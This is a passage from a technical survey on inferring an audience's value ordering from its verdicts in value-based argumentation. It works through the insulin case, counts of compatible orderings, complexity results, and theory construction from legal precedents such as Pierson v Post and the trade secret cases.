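Lisowski and colleagues combine the individual orderings into a group ordering using the Borda rule, which gives each value one point for every value ranked below it and adds up the points. If the second expert has the first ordering, the group ranks fairness above the environment, so the artisans' objection succeeds and the group rejects the ban. If the expert has the second ordering, fairness and the environment tie, and the example's tie-breaking rule favours the environment, so both objections fail and the group accepts the ban. The group's decision therefore depends on a preference that cannot be inferred from the reports.

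The choice of labels and common attacks can matter in the same way. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, with four or more values, only two kinds of rule for combining orderings always avoid this problem. One lets one person decide the result, and the other can override a preference that everybody shares.

### Reasons other than preferences

Airiau and colleagues stress that people may report different attacks for reasons other than their preferences. They may interpret an argument differently, especially if part of it is unstated, or they may disagree about which value it promotes. A successful explanation shows only that differences in preferences could have produced the reports.

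A failed explanation can help to locate the disagreement. Suppose one person says that argument A defeats argument B, another says that B defeats A, and a third says that neither defeats the other. The shared set of attacks must then include an attack in each direction, so the third person would have to rank each argument's value above the other's, which is impossible. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could detect this and ask the third person whether they really see no attack between A and B.

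The observer also has to decide what it means when someone doesn't mention an argument. Airiau and colleagues mostly assume that the person doesn't know about it, but they consider other possibilities. In one of their examples, with three people and six arguments, two values are enough if people leave out only arguments they don't know. If people leave out arguments whose values are taboo to them, the explanation needs five values. If leaving out an argument means rejecting every attack that involves it, no explanation exists.

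Some evidence counts against the assumption that people share labels and attacks. In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023) asked 64 students about a version of the insulin case. One argument was that the diabetic may take the insulin if she replaces it afterwards. Bench-Capon labels this argument with the value of property, but only one student chose property alone. About 38% chose life, 31% chose both, and 30% chose neither. The students' views about which arguments defeated which also mostly differed from Bench-Capon's version of the debate.

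A model can allow for this by giving each person their own labels. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), people may differ about how far a proposition promotes or violates a value. With personal labels, the rationalisation problem would again split into one problem per person, even with a limit on the number of values. But people with opposite orderings could make the same report. Suppose one person thinks A promotes enterprise and C promotes equality, and ranks equality higher. Another person swaps the labels and ranks enterprise higher. Both will drop A's attack on C.

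## What the accepted arguments leave undetermined

An ordering can explain an audience's verdicts and still contain preferences that the verdicts don't support. In the four-argument insulin case, an audience that thinks Hal should take the insulin and pay for it accepts A1, A3, A10 and A11. The orderings LH ≻ LC ≻ WH ≻ WC and LC ≻ LH ≻ WH ≻ WC explain these verdicts equally well, so an observer who found the first ordering and stopped there might make the unsupported claim that the audience puts Hal's life above Carla's.

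An ordering is *sufficient* if it produces the observed verdicts. A preference is *forced* if every sufficient ordering contains it. FIND AUDIENCE and the search from the top both look for a sufficient ordering, but only forced preferences follow from the verdicts.

### Counting the orderings that remain

Six of the 24 orderings produce the accepted set {A1, A3, A10, A11}:

- LH ≻ LC ≻ WH ≻ WC
- LH ≻ LC ≻ WC ≻ WH
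- LC ≻ LH ≻ WH ≻ WC
- LC ≻ LH ≻ WC ≻ WH
- LH ≻ WC ≻ LC ≻ WH
- LC ≻ WH ≻ LH ≻ WC

| Preference | Orderings that contain it, out of six |
|---|---|
| LH ≻ WC | 6 |
| LC ≻ WH | 6 |
| LH ≻ WH | 5 |
| LC ≻ WC | 5 |
| LH ≻ LC | 3 |
| WH ≻ WC | 3 |

The accepted arguments force only the first two preferences. The observer has learned nothing about whose life ranks higher, or whose wealth does. "Five out of six" is a probability only if the observer initially thought all 24 orderings equally likely.

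These six orderings give the same result for every argument in the fragment, so their differences have no effect until the circumstances change. If neither Hal nor Carla has money, then A2, the argument that Hal should not take the insulin, to protect Carla's life, becomes a serious objection to A1. A1 is then acceptable under three of the six orderings and unacceptable under the other three.

With more values, listing the orderings soon becomes impossible, but an observer who knows the whole accepted set can count them without a list. In the search from the top, whether a value can take the next place depends on which values already have places, and their order doesn't matter. The observer can therefore work out, for each set of values, how many ways there are to fill the top places with exactly that set. To get this number, take each value in the set that could have been placed last and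 add up the numbers for the set without it. Fifteen values have only 32,768 such sets to go through. (This way of counting is not from the literature on value-based argumentation.)

### Evidence that no list of preferences can express

The verdicts in the insulin fragment amount to two preferences, LH ≻ WC and LC ≻ WH, and every ordering that includes both fits the verdicts. Verdicts don't always reduce to preferences between pairs of values. Suppose there are only three arguments, with values a, b and c. The arguments with values b and c both attack the one with value a, and an audience accepts the two attackers and rejects the argument they attack.

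The audience rejects the argument if at least one of the attacks succeeds. That rules out only the two orderings with a at the top, leaving four:

- b ≻ a ≻ c
- b ≻ c ≻ a
- c ≻ a ≻ b
- c ≻ b ≻ a

Three of the four remaining orderings put b above a, three put c above a, and two put b above c. No preference holds in all four, so the only partial ordering compatible with all of them is the empty one, which is also compatible with the two orderings that the verdict ruled out. Therefore, no partial ordering describes exactly what the observer has learned, which is that at least one of b and c ranks above a.

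FIND AUDIENCE has to return a partial ordering, so in step 5b it picks one of the two attackers arbitrarily. If it picks the one with value b, it returns b ≻ a, which rules out c ≻ a ≻ b, even though that may be the audience's real ordering. This answer correctly solves Set Acceptance, since all three orderings compatible with b ≻ a produce the accepted set, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about the audience.

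In the insulin case, for example, Coleman rejects A1 when neither person has money. This rejection requires Carla's life or her wealth to rank above Hal's life. Sixteen of the 24 possible orderings meet that requirement, and the order within each of the six pairs of values is still open. If each person's life also ranks above their own wealth, only three orderings remain, and all of them put Carla's life above Hal's.

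### Values that never meet in an attack

An observer who knows the labels and how preferences affect attacks may still be unable to determine the full ordering, for several reasons. The simplest is that two values never conflict in the debate. In the insulin fragment, for example, no attack connects A1 and A10 to A3 and A11.

Zaninotto and colleagues use a debate with the same structure to explain why they do not compare arguments in unconnected parts of a debate. Arguments in one part have no effect on verdicts in the other, so the verdicts contain no information about how the two parts compare. Values can still be compared across parts, because the same value can appear in both. If one part shows that an audience ranks life above property and the other shows that it ranks property above enterprise, then it must rank life above enterprise, even though no argument about life conflicted with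 one about enterprise.

This kind of chain cannot settle the order of two adjacent values in the audience's ordering. If no attack connects the two values, swapping them does not change the reports. Lisowski and colleagues made this point about reports of successful attacks, and it applies equally to reports of accepted arguments.

Many orderings can remain. Suppose ten values form five pairs, with attacks only between the two values in each pair. Even if the verdicts settle all five comparisons, 113,400 of the 3,628,800 orderings still fit.

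### Arguments that every audience accepts

An attack between two values may also reveal nothing about an audience's value ordering, because a verdict is informative only if some other ordering would have changed it. Every audience accepts A10 and A11, so learning that a particular audience accepts them does not narrow down its value ordering.

In Bench-Capon's example with colours, audiences with opposite value orderings both accept the red argument a, but for different reasons. We can't tell which reason applied just from knowing that an audience accepts a.

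Agreement about an argument is poor evidence of shared values. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow for this when they define "grounds for agreement" between two audiences, each of which may have only a partial ordering of values. Either both audiences can accept the argument or neither can, but they need not do so under the same complete ordering. Requiring a common ordering would be too strict, they point out, because two audiences that disagree about a single pair of values have no complete ordering in common.

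Coleman's position shows how an uninformative argument can seem to reveal a preference. When neither person has money, A2 is accepted under all 24 value orderings. The dialogue defending A2 nevertheless recorded the preference LC ≻ WH, which holds in only twelve of them.

### Ties

The count so far assumes that the audience ranks no two values equally. Allowing ties increases the number of possible rankings of four values from 24 to 75. Thirteen of the 75 contain both LH ≻ WC and LC ≻ WH. Five of these put Hal's life first, five put Carla's life first, and three rank the two lives equally. One of those three is the neutral observer's ranking from Bench-Capon and colleagues, which also ranks the two people's wealth equally.

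An attack succeeds when the two values tie, so an audience that rejects A3 because of A11 has shown only that it ranks Hal's wealth at least as high as Carla's life. An audience shows a strict preference when it accepts both an argument and its attacker. If no accepted argument attacks another, an audience that ranks all the values equally could also have accepted the same set.

An audience that ranks some values equally may have more than one possible accepted set. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, if Hal and Carla both have money, A3 (Hal should compensate Carla) and A5 (Carla should buy more insulin) attack each other. Both plans keep Carla alive, so the choice depends on whose wealth matters more. An audience that ranks their wealth equally could accept either argument, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard both choices as morally correct. If the audience happens to choose A3, an observer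 who assumes there are no ties will conclude that it cares more about Carla's wealth than Hal's.

### Facts standing in for values

The same verdict can point to different preferences depending on the facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon work out when an audience accepts A1 and A3 in each of four situations, assuming that each person's life ranks above their own wealth. As noted earlier, that assumption allows six orderings. The table adds how many of them each acceptance leaves:

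| Who has money | Accepting A1 shows | Orderings left | Accepting A3 shows | Orderings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | LH ≻ LC | 3 | cannot happen | – |
| Only Carla | LH ≻ WC | 5 | cannot happen | – |
| Only Hal | LH ≻ WC | 5 | LC ≻ WH | 5 |
| Both | LH ≻ WC | 5 | WC ≻ WH | 3 |

An observer who doesn't know who has money can still draw the weaker conclusion in each column. Accepting A1 shows LH ≻ WC in all four situations, because LH ≻ LC and LC ≻ WC imply it. Accepting A3 shows at least LC ≻ WH. Rejecting A3 may show nothing about values, since every audience rejects it if Hal cannot pay.

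The inference depends on what the audience believes about the facts. Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does. If he has none and takes the insulin, he may value his life above hers, or he may think that she can buy more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use this uncertainty to argue that taking the insulin is excusable even if Carla turns out to have no money. The same uncertainty means that an observer cannot infer LH ≻ LC from the act.

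### Coleman and Christie again

This affects Bench-Capon and colleagues' main conclusion from the insulin case, that Coleman and Christie differ over whose interests we may favour. They say that if a choice is necessary, Coleman will favour Carla and Christie will favour Hal.

The preferences they derive do not show such a difference. The dialogue recorded LC ≻ WH for Coleman and LH ≻ WC for Christie, and one audience can hold both. The orderings that contain both are the six listed at the start of this section. Coleman and Christie differ instead on the facts: Coleman's position includes A6, that Carla has no money, while Christie's includes A4, that she has some.

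A difference in facts alone can explain the two verdicts. Consider an audience with the ordering LC ≻ LH ≻ WC ≻ WH, and suppose that Hal has no money. If Carla has none either, A2 defeats A1, and the audience agrees with Coleman that Hal should not take the insulin. If Carla has money, A4 defeats A2 and A10's attack on A1 fails, so the audience agrees with Christie that he should. Four of the 24 orderings produce both verdicts in this way, namely those with LC ≻ LH ≻ WC and WH in any position.

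Bench-Capon and colleagues may still be right about the two theorists. Christie thought nobody should die because of poverty, which suggests he would let Hal take the insulin even if Carla could not replace it. If so, he ranks Hal's life above Carla's, and Coleman, who would not let Hal take it, ranks hers above Hal's (assuming Coleman also ranks her life above her wealth). But this conclusion requires both theorists' verdicts on the same facts, and the dialogue did not use any.

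### Testing whether a preference is forced

We can test whether a preference is forced by adding the opposite preference to the evidence and looking for an ordering that fits. If no ordering fits, the preference is forced.

This is quick when the observer knows the whole accepted set. To test whether v ≻ w is forced, the search from the top places v only after w. For the accepted set {A1, A3, A10, A11}, testing LH ≻ WC requires placing WC before LH. But LH must already be placed before WC, because A10 attacks A1 and the audience accepts both. Neither value can be placed first, so the preference is forced. Testing LH ≻ LC requires placing LC before LH, and the search finds an ordering that does so, LC ≻ LH ≻ WH ≻ WC, so this preference is not forced.

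An observer who has one sufficient ordering needs to test only the preferences in it, since any forced preference must be among them. Fifteen values have 105 pairs, so 105 searches are enough. Each search takes time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

In the three-value example, these tests correctly show that no single preference is forced, but they don't show that b or c must rank above a. A similar test does, by requiring a to be placed before both b and c. Since a already can't be placed until b or c has been, the search can't place any value first. The same method works for any claim that at least one of several preferences must hold.

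Testing whether the audience must rank v above w is much harder when the observer knows only that it accepts a single argument. Bench-Capon and colleagues proved this problem Dᵖ-complete, and they call its general version Audiences at Issue. The argument must be accepted under some ordering with v ≻ w and under no ordering with w ≻ v. Checking the first condition is an NP question, because one such ordering proves that it holds, while checking the second is a co-NP question, because one counterexample proves that it fails. A Dᵖ-complete problem is as hard as any that combines one question of each kind.

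Their proof starts from a standard Dᵖ-complete problem. Given two logical formulas, F and G, is it true that F has a solution and G has none? They introduce a new variable z and combine the formulas into

(not z or F) and (z or G).

If z is true, the combined formula reduces to F, and if z is false, it reduces to G. So the combined formula has solutions with z true and none with z false exactly when F has a solution and G has none. The translation described earlier turns this formula into a debate in which ranking the value "z-true" above "z-false" makes z true. An audience that accepts Φ, the argument for the whole formula, thereby reveals that it ranks "z-true" above "z-false" exactly when F has a solution and G has none.

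For example, let F be "y" and G be "y and not y". G has no solution, so z must be true, and accepting Φ reveals the preference. If G is "not y" instead, z can be true or false, so accepting Φ does not determine the preference.

An observer who trusts the verdict already knows that some ordering accepts the argument, which leaves only the co-NP question. That is still hard. If F is a formula that is always true, the preference is forced exactly when G has no solution, and showing that a formula has no solution is itself co-NP-complete. (This last step is not in their paper.)

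### Choosing the next argument to ask about

An observer who can question the audience may be able to determine the rest of its value ordering. The best question depends on whether the aim is to persuade the audience or to learn its ordering. *Comfort or safety?* describes how to gather a person's concerns and preferences to choose arguments that will persuade them. An argument that every audience accepts is ideal for persuasion, but asking whether this audience accepts it reveals nothing about how it orders its values.

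A yes-or-no verdict divides the remaining orderings into two groups, and the observer may be left with the larger one. To be sure of identifying an ordering of k values, the observer therefore needs at least log₂(k!) verdicts. For four values, log₂ 24 is about 4.6, so the observer needs at least five verdicts. Ten values require at least 22, and fifteen require at least 41. A lucky observer may need fewer. In the city development example, one acceptance identified the whole ordering of three values, but a rejection would have left five of the six orderings.

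The best question divides the orderings as evenly as possible. Asking which of the two lives ranks higher divides the six orderings at the start of this section three and three, while asking whether Hal's life ranks above his wealth divides them five and one. To ask about a pair of values directly, the observer needs an argument that has one of the values and only one attacker, which must have the other value and be unattacked itself.

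Mathematicians have studied how evenly such a comparison can divide the orderings compatible with a partial ordering, because the same question arises in sorting. Under the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, every partial ordering that is not already complete has a pair for which each answer leaves at least a third of the orderings. Kahn and Saks proved a weaker version with 3/11 in place of 1/3, and Felsner and Trotter (1993) improved that bound slightly in *Balancing Pairs in Partially Ordered Sets*. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (2026) gives the first general result towards the conjecture in over thirty years. One obstacle was that the conjecture is false for infinite orderings, and the known methods could not distinguish those from finite ones.

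The general conjecture remains open, but *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026) covers every partial ordering of up to fourteen elements, which is enough for most value-based debates. In the earlier example of ten values in five pairs, it implies that 29 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to identify the ordering, while at least 17 are necessary. These results apply only when the evidence reduces to preferences between pairs of values, which it does not in the three-value example. They guarantee that a good comparison exists, but the observer still has to find an argument that tests it.

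In the insulin case, changing the facts provides such arguments. If each person's life ranks above their own wealth and there are no ties, three questions are enough to identify any of the six possible orderings. (This procedure is not from the literature.)

1. Suppose neither person has money. Should Hal take the insulin? Yes means LH ≻ LC, and no means LC ≻ LH.
2. Suppose both have money. Should Hal compensate Carla? Yes means WC ≻ WH, and no means WH ≻ WC.
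3. If the answers favoured the same person both times, suppose only that person has money. If that person is Hal, ask whether he should compensate Carla. If it is Carla, ask whether he should take the insulin. The answer shows whether the favoured person's wealth ranks above the other person's life.

If the first two answers favour different people, they already identify the ordering, and the third question is unnecessary.

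The procedure gives a wrong answer for an audience that ranks the two lives equally. When neither person has money, A2's attack on A1 succeeds because of the tie, so the audience says that Hal should not take the insulin, and the observer records LC ≻ LH. The observer can detect this error by asking the first question with the roles reversed, so that Carla has lost her insulin and Hal still has his. An audience that ranks Carla's life higher will say that she should take his, but one that ranks the lives equally will say that she should not.

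## Reading a value ordering out of decided court cases

We can treat a court as an audience whose decisions show which arguments it accepts. When a court finds for the plaintiff, it accepts the plaintiff's argument and rejects the defendant's. If each side relied on a single value, the decision would show that the winner's value ranked at least as high as the loser's. But each side usually has several reasons, so a decision shows only that one combination of reasons outweighed another.

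### From factors to values

Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003), in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, give a method for getting from decisions to values. It builds what they call a theory of the decided cases:

1. Describe each case by its factors. A factor is a feature of the case that gives a reason to decide for one particular side.
2. Give each factor the value that deciding for that side would promote.
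3. Turn the factors into rules, such as "if the plaintiff was earning a living, find for the plaintiff". A rule can combine several factors that favour the same side.
4. When opposing rules apply to a decided case, record that the winner's rule beat the loser's.
5. Record the same preference between the sets of values that the two rules promote.
6. In a new case, follow the rule whose values rank higher.

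A theory explains a case if one of its rules gives the actual outcome and no opposing rule defeats that rule. Opposing rules defeat each other when the theory has no preference between them. Someone building a theory may add a preference that no decided case supports, but Bench-Capon and Sartor call such preferences arbitrary and count them against the theory.

### The wild animal cases

Their example, which they took from Berman and Hafner, consists of three disputes about wild animals:

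| Case | What the defendant did | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v Post* | Killed and took a fox that the plaintiff was hunting on open land | None | No possession | Defendant |
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* | Scared wild ducks away from the pond where the plaintiff caught them for a living | Livelihood, own land | No possession | Plaintiff |
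| *Young v Hitchens* | Caught fish for a living by slipping into the plaintiff's closing nets | Livelihood | No possession, defendant's livelihood | Defendant |

The factor "no possession" means that the plaintiff had not yet caught the animal. It promotes clarity, because finding for the defendant then keeps the law clear and discourages needless lawsuits. The factor "own land" promotes property, and the factors for each side's livelihood promote productivity.

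*Pierson* shows no preference between values, because only the defendant has a factor in his favor. *Keeble* does show one, and Bench-Capon and Sartor ask what it implies for *Young*, which they treat as undecided.

The plaintiff in *Young*, a fisherman, can argue that livelihood outweighed lack of possession in *Keeble*, so productivity ranks above clarity and he should win. The defendant has two possible replies.

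One argument is that the plaintiff in *Keeble* won because he was earning a living on his own land. If so, the decision shows only that productivity and property together rank above clarity. The fisherman was not on his own land, so *Keeble* doesn't settle his case. To win, the defendant must also argue that clarity ranks above productivity, but no precedent supports that ranking.

In the other reply, productivity still ranks above clarity, but the defendant was earning a living too. Finding for the defendant therefore promotes both values, while finding for the plaintiff promotes only productivity. No precedent supports preferring the larger set either, but Bench-Capon and Sartor find the preference plausible because the larger set includes everything in the smaller one. According to Berman and Hafner, the judges in *Young* seem to have reasoned this way.

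Both replies explain all three decisions but rank clarity and productivity in opposite orders. The method would even allow a theory in which the plaintiff in *Keeble* won only because of his land.

To count the orderings that remain, we need a rule for comparing sets of values. Prakken, whose *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) also compares conflicting precedents by their values, proposed ignoring the values that both sets share and preferring the set with the most important remaining value. If we include every factor and use this rule, the three decisions rule out only the two orderings with clarity at the top. The other four all fit. (This count is not from the literature.)

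A fourth case could settle the question. Suppose the plaintiff hunts ducks for a living on common land, and the defendant, who scares them away, is not earning a living. Then the only factor favoring the plaintiff is livelihood, and the only factor favoring the defendant is that the plaintiff did not possess the ducks, so the decision would show how the court ranks productivity against clarity.

Without such a case, Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring theories that explain more cases, contain no contradictions and use fewer arbitrary preferences. They also value simplicity, which favours leaving out the land in *Keeble*. But anyone can challenge a theory that leaves out a factor by putting it back. They conclude that choosing between simplicity and completeness requires rereading the judgments.

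### How the choice of factors changes the ranking

The table treats the hunter in *Pierson* as having no reason on his side, but a dissenting opinion in that case argued that fox hunting was useful enough to deserve legal protection. Suppose we add this as a factor that promotes productivity. *Pierson* then has a factor on each side, and the defendant's victory puts clarity above productivity. To explain *Keeble* as well, property must rank above clarity. The three decisions now fit only one ordering, property ≻ clarity ≻ productivity, which contradicts the reasoning that Berman and Hafner attribute to the judges in *Young*. (This calculation is not from the literature.)

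The method also treats the three courts as one audience, although *Keeble* is from England in 1707, *Pierson* from New York in 1805, and *Young* from England in 1844. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge that values differ between jurisdictions and change over time. A rule's effect on a value can also change. They suggest that protecting hunters may once have promoted productivity but might now reduce it by harming tourism.

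### CATE: building theories by hand

Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction and application*, tested the method on American trade secret law. Their program, CATE, lets a user build a theory and then applies it to cases. They used 14 cases to build and refine their theories and another 18 to test them.

They took 26 factors from an earlier program, CATO, and assigned them to five values:

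- **confidentiality agreements**, which the law should encourage;
- **reasonable efforts** by people to protect their own secrets;
- **legitimate means** of competing, such as working out how a product is made;
- **questionable means**, such as bribery, which the law should discourage;
- **material worth**, meaning that the secret was valuable.

They describe this step as "more common sense and knowledge engineering than legal analysis", but their values closely match the five issues in another program based on the relevant law.

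They built three theories. For the "safe" theory, they used all the factors in four cases and inferred no more than those decisions justified. For the "simple" theory, they used as few factors as possible. For the "value-driven" theory, they chose a ranking first, then looked for cases to support it.

The table shows how many cases each theory failed to explain once it included all 26 factors. In one version, the highest-ranked factor decided the case. In the other, each value had a weight and the side with the larger total won.

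| Theory | Errors in the 18 test cases, highest-ranked factor decides | Errors in all 32 cases, weighted values |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 1 |
| Simple | 6 | 5 |
| Value-driven | 4 | 2 |

The middle column shows test results for theories that the researchers had refined by reordering some rules by hand. Before the reordering, the theories made 11, 9 and 5 errors.

### AGATHA: searching for theories automatically

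*AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) automated the process with a program that simulates an argument between the two sides of a case. The sides take turns citing precedents, answering them with other precedents, or pointing out how a precedent differs from the current case. Each move changes the theory.

AGATHA produced ten theories from the wild animal cases, some of them identical. Six rank productivity above clarity, two rank clarity above productivity, and two do not compare them directly.

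With eight trade secret precedents, there were already 2,855 theories. Chorley and Bench-Capon therefore made the search selective, using a second program, ETHEL, to score each theory on

- simplicity, with 100 points for a single preference between rules, 10% less for each additional one, and deductions for preferences not taken directly from cases;
- the percentage of cases explained, with half credit when the theory gave no answer;
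- the same percentage after adding all the factors;
- its place in the argument, with a bonus for each further round and another if the opponent had no reply.

The best theories explained 31 of 33 cases, but results depended on which case started the argument. *Technicon*, which had four factors for the plaintiff and three for the defendant, led to a theory that explained 31 cases. *Ferranti*, which had one factor for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, led to a theory that explained only eight, or 24 after adding all the factors.

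Another theory that explained 31 cases came from a simulated argument about Mason, a restaurant owner who had told a Jack Daniel's salesman part of his recipe for a cocktail. The distillery won the simulated argument, although Mason had won the real case.

For comparison, Chorley and Bench-Capon cite a study of ten methods on 187 trade secret cases. The best, the program IBP, was right 91.4% of the time. Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, reached 86.5%, and no other method exceeded 77.8%. AGATHA's 31 out of 33 (94%) is higher, but ETHEL chose the theories using the same 33 cases, so the figure measures how well a theory can be made to fit known decisions rather than how well it predicts new ones.

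### What the trade secret decisions show about values

A theory can explain most cases without its value ranking doing much of the work. Suppose we ignore values, count the factors on each side, and find for the defendant if the numbers are equal. This explains 30 of CATE's 32 cases. It also explains 30 of AGATHA's 33, which include a second version of one case. (The calculations in this subsection are not from the literature.)

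The decisions contain some evidence about values, but it goes against the ranking that Chorley and Bench-Capon chose for their value-driven theory. The two put confidentiality agreements first and legitimate means second, and supported this with *Televation*, in which a plaintiff with a confidentiality factor beat a defendant with a legitimate-means factor. But that plaintiff also had a factor promoting legitimate means, so its win doesn't show which value ranks higher.

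*Scientology* is more informative. The plaintiff's factors promoted confidentiality agreements and reasonable efforts, the defendant's factors promoted legitimate means and reasonable efforts, and the defendant won. If we set aside the value both sides share, legitimate means must rank above confidentiality agreements. In *CMI*, each side's factors promoted the same values as in *Scientology*, and the defendant also won.

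However, no ordering explains all the decisions under Prakken's rule. Four cases are enough to show this:

| Case | What the decision requires |
|---|---|
| *Scientology* | Legitimate means ≻ confidentiality agreements |
| *Goldberg* | Confidentiality agreements ≻ reasonable efforts |
| *Robinson* | Reasonable efforts ≻ questionable means |
| *FMC* | Confidentiality agreements or questionable means ≻ legitimate means |

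The first three requirements put legitimate means above both of the values in the last row, which contradicts *FMC*.

Weights avoid the contradiction because two less important values can together outweigh a more important one. For example, we can give legitimate means a weight of 9, confidentiality agreements 8, reasonable efforts 6, and the other two values 2 each. If each value counts once per side, these weights explain every case except *Mineral Deposits*. An observer who assumed that the most important value always decides the case would have concluded that the courts were inconsistent.

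### Priorities between reasons

The philosopher John Horty's account of precedent raises a more basic objection. He holds that a decision gives the winning side's reason priority over the opposing reasons in that case, but implies nothing about the values behind them. A later court must respect this priority if the same winning reason is present and the other side has no new reasons. *Keeble* therefore leaves the court in *Young* free to decide either way, because the defendant's livelihood is a new reason.

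Two of the trade secret cases show why the distinction matters. In both *Sheets* and *Mineral Deposits*, the only factor favoring the plaintiff was that the two sides' products were identical, which promotes material worth. The plaintiff lost in *Sheets*, where it had taken no security measures and had disclosed the secret in public. In *Mineral Deposits*, the plaintiff won even though it had disclosed information in negotiations and two factors about reverse engineering favored the defendant.

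As priorities between reasons, these decisions are consistent, because the defendants had different reasons. As preferences between values, they conflict. *Sheets* puts reasonable efforts above material worth, while *Mineral Deposits* puts material worth above reasonable efforts and legitimate means together. (This comparison is not from the literature.)

Supporters of the value-based approach accept part of the objection. Chorley and Bench-Capon grant that lawyers would probably want to rank values in the context of a particular case, and Bench-Capon and colleagues say that nobody can rank their aspirations outside a particular context.

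Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that precedents often leave judges free to decide either way, and that judges then consider which decision would better serve the purposes of the law. Priorities between reasons cannot predict what judges will do in these cases, but a value ranking might. In *Truth and Consequence*, Bench-Capon (2001) claims that considering social purposes gives precedents more predictive power. In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that attempts to go beyond precedent draw conclusions that the precedents do not fully justify. An inferred value ranking is therefore a hypothesis about future decisions, and a court can reject it without contradicting its earlier ones.

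A conflict between values may also mean that the description of a case is incomplete. Chorley and Bench-Capon think the court in *Mineral Deposits* relied on something that none of the 26 factors captures. They cite a commentary saying that the product had been loaned in confidence.

Their main evidence for using values comes from adding factors they had not used to build a theory and ranking those factors only by their values. With weighted values, the safe theory's errors fell from five to one. But each added factor also came with a label for the side it favoured, and counting those labels alone explains 30 of the 32 cases. A better test would be to assign the factors to values at random and see whether the theory then explains fewer cases.

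## Estimating value orderings from people's imperfect judgments

Exact methods treat every verdict as certain, so even occasional mistakes can make them fail. Suppose someone judges each of the four arguments in the insulin fragment, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Every audience accepts A10 and A11, so no ordering fits if either of those verdicts is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. In another 15% of cases, only verdicts on A1 or A3 are wrong, and the method finds the wrong orderings. An exact method therefore fails about a third of the time. With twenty such verdicts, all of them would be right only 12% of the time.

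### Giving each ordering a probability

An observer can allow for errors by giving each ordering a probability instead of ruling orderings out. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each ordering's probability by the chance that a person with that ordering would have given the observed verdict, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The calculations in this subsection are not from the literature.)

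Suppose all 24 orderings are equally likely at the start. Half of them put Hal's life above Carla's wealth (LH ≻ WC). A person with one of those orderings accepts A1 90% of the time, and anyone else accepts it by mistake 10% of the time. After one acceptance, the probability that LH ≻ WC is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Each of the twelve orderings with LH ≻ WC now has a probability of 7.5%, and each of the others about 0.8%.

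Further verdicts are easier to handle as odds. With a 10% error rate, each acceptance multiplies the odds of LH ≻ WC by nine, and each rejection divides them by nine. An acceptance and a rejection cancel out, whereas an exact method would find a contradiction. The table shows how quickly the probability rises:

| Independent verdicts for LH ≻ WC | 10% error rate | 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 70% |
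| Two | 98.8% | 84% |
| Three | 99.9% | 93% |

A person who misunderstood the story will probably make the same mistake if asked about A1 again, so the two verdicts are not independent. A better check is a new case that tests the same ranking, such as whether Hal may take Carla's car to get to a hospital.

No value ordering can explain rejecting A10. If someone rejects it, the probabilities of the orderings don't change, because that answer is equally unlikely under all of them. But the observer may conclude that this person makes more mistakes than expected and trust their other verdicts less.

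More verdicts on the same arguments cannot settle a ranking that those arguments leave undetermined. If someone accepts A1 and A3 a hundred times each, the probability that Hal's life ranks above Carla's is still 50%. The estimate also depends on the starting probabilities. If each person's life must rank above their own wealth, five of the six possible orderings have LH ≻ WC. A single rejection of A1 then reduces the probability of LH ≻ WC to 36%, compared with 10% if all 24 orderings were equally likely at first.

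### Inferring attacks from noisy verdicts

Kido and Liao (2019) also used Bayes' rule in *A Bayesian Approach to Direct and Inverse Abstract Argumentation Problems*, but to infer which arguments attack each other. In their example, a professor wants research money spread widely, and an official wants it concentrated on promising projects. Neither mentions a conflict, but if people never accept both arguments, the two probably conflict.

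Each possible attack starts with a probability. The observer then scores each possible set of attacks by how well it explains people's verdicts. For each person, the observer finds the accepted set that comes closest to that person's verdicts and counts the arguments on which the two match. If m of the n arguments match, the score is

(wᵐ − 1) / (wⁿ − 1),

where w is a number greater than 1 that sets the penalty for mismatches. When w is very large, only a perfect match counts. When w is 9, each further match makes the verdicts about nine times as likely, much like a 10% error rate.

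This gives an answer even when no exact solution exists. Suppose one person accepts both of two arguments and another accepts neither. No set of attacks produces both of these judgments. With w = 2, the product of the two people's scores is 1/3 if the arguments attack each other, 1/9 if only one attacks the other, and 0 if neither does. If all four possibilities were equally likely at first (a one-way attack can go in either direction), mutual attack now has a probability of 60%.

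Kido and Liao tested the method on 29 people who agreed or disagreed with ten arguments from an online forum. There are too many possible sets of attacks to score them all, so their program took a random sample, repeatedly reconsidering one attack at a time. Its predictions for people who were not in its training data were about 80% accurate at best.

That figure says little about whether people follow the theory, because the program gets to compare each person with whichever accepted set suits them best. Suppose the ten arguments form five pairs, and the arguments in each pair attack each other. The definition of an accepted set used in the test then allows either argument in a pair, or neither. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would fit one of these options perfectly for three-quarters of the pairs and get half marks for the rest, so the measured accuracy would be 87.5%. (This calculation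 is not from the paper.)

To infer value orderings instead, an observer would fix the attacks and value labels and let the ordering vary from person to person. Kido and Liao assume that everyone shares the same attacks and that people differ only in which accepted set they choose. A complete value ordering gives only one accepted set, so the program could no longer choose the set that makes its results look best, and the test would be harder to pass. When there are too many orderings to score individually, the sampling method would still work if it swapped neighbouring values instead of changing attacks.

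### Do people's verdicts follow a value ordering?

All of this assumes that people's verdicts come from a value ordering, apart from occasional mistakes. Bodanza and Freidin tested that assumption in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*. They ran four experiments, all with Argentine undergraduates who had not studied logic. The first was the one described earlier, in which students disagreed about value labels.

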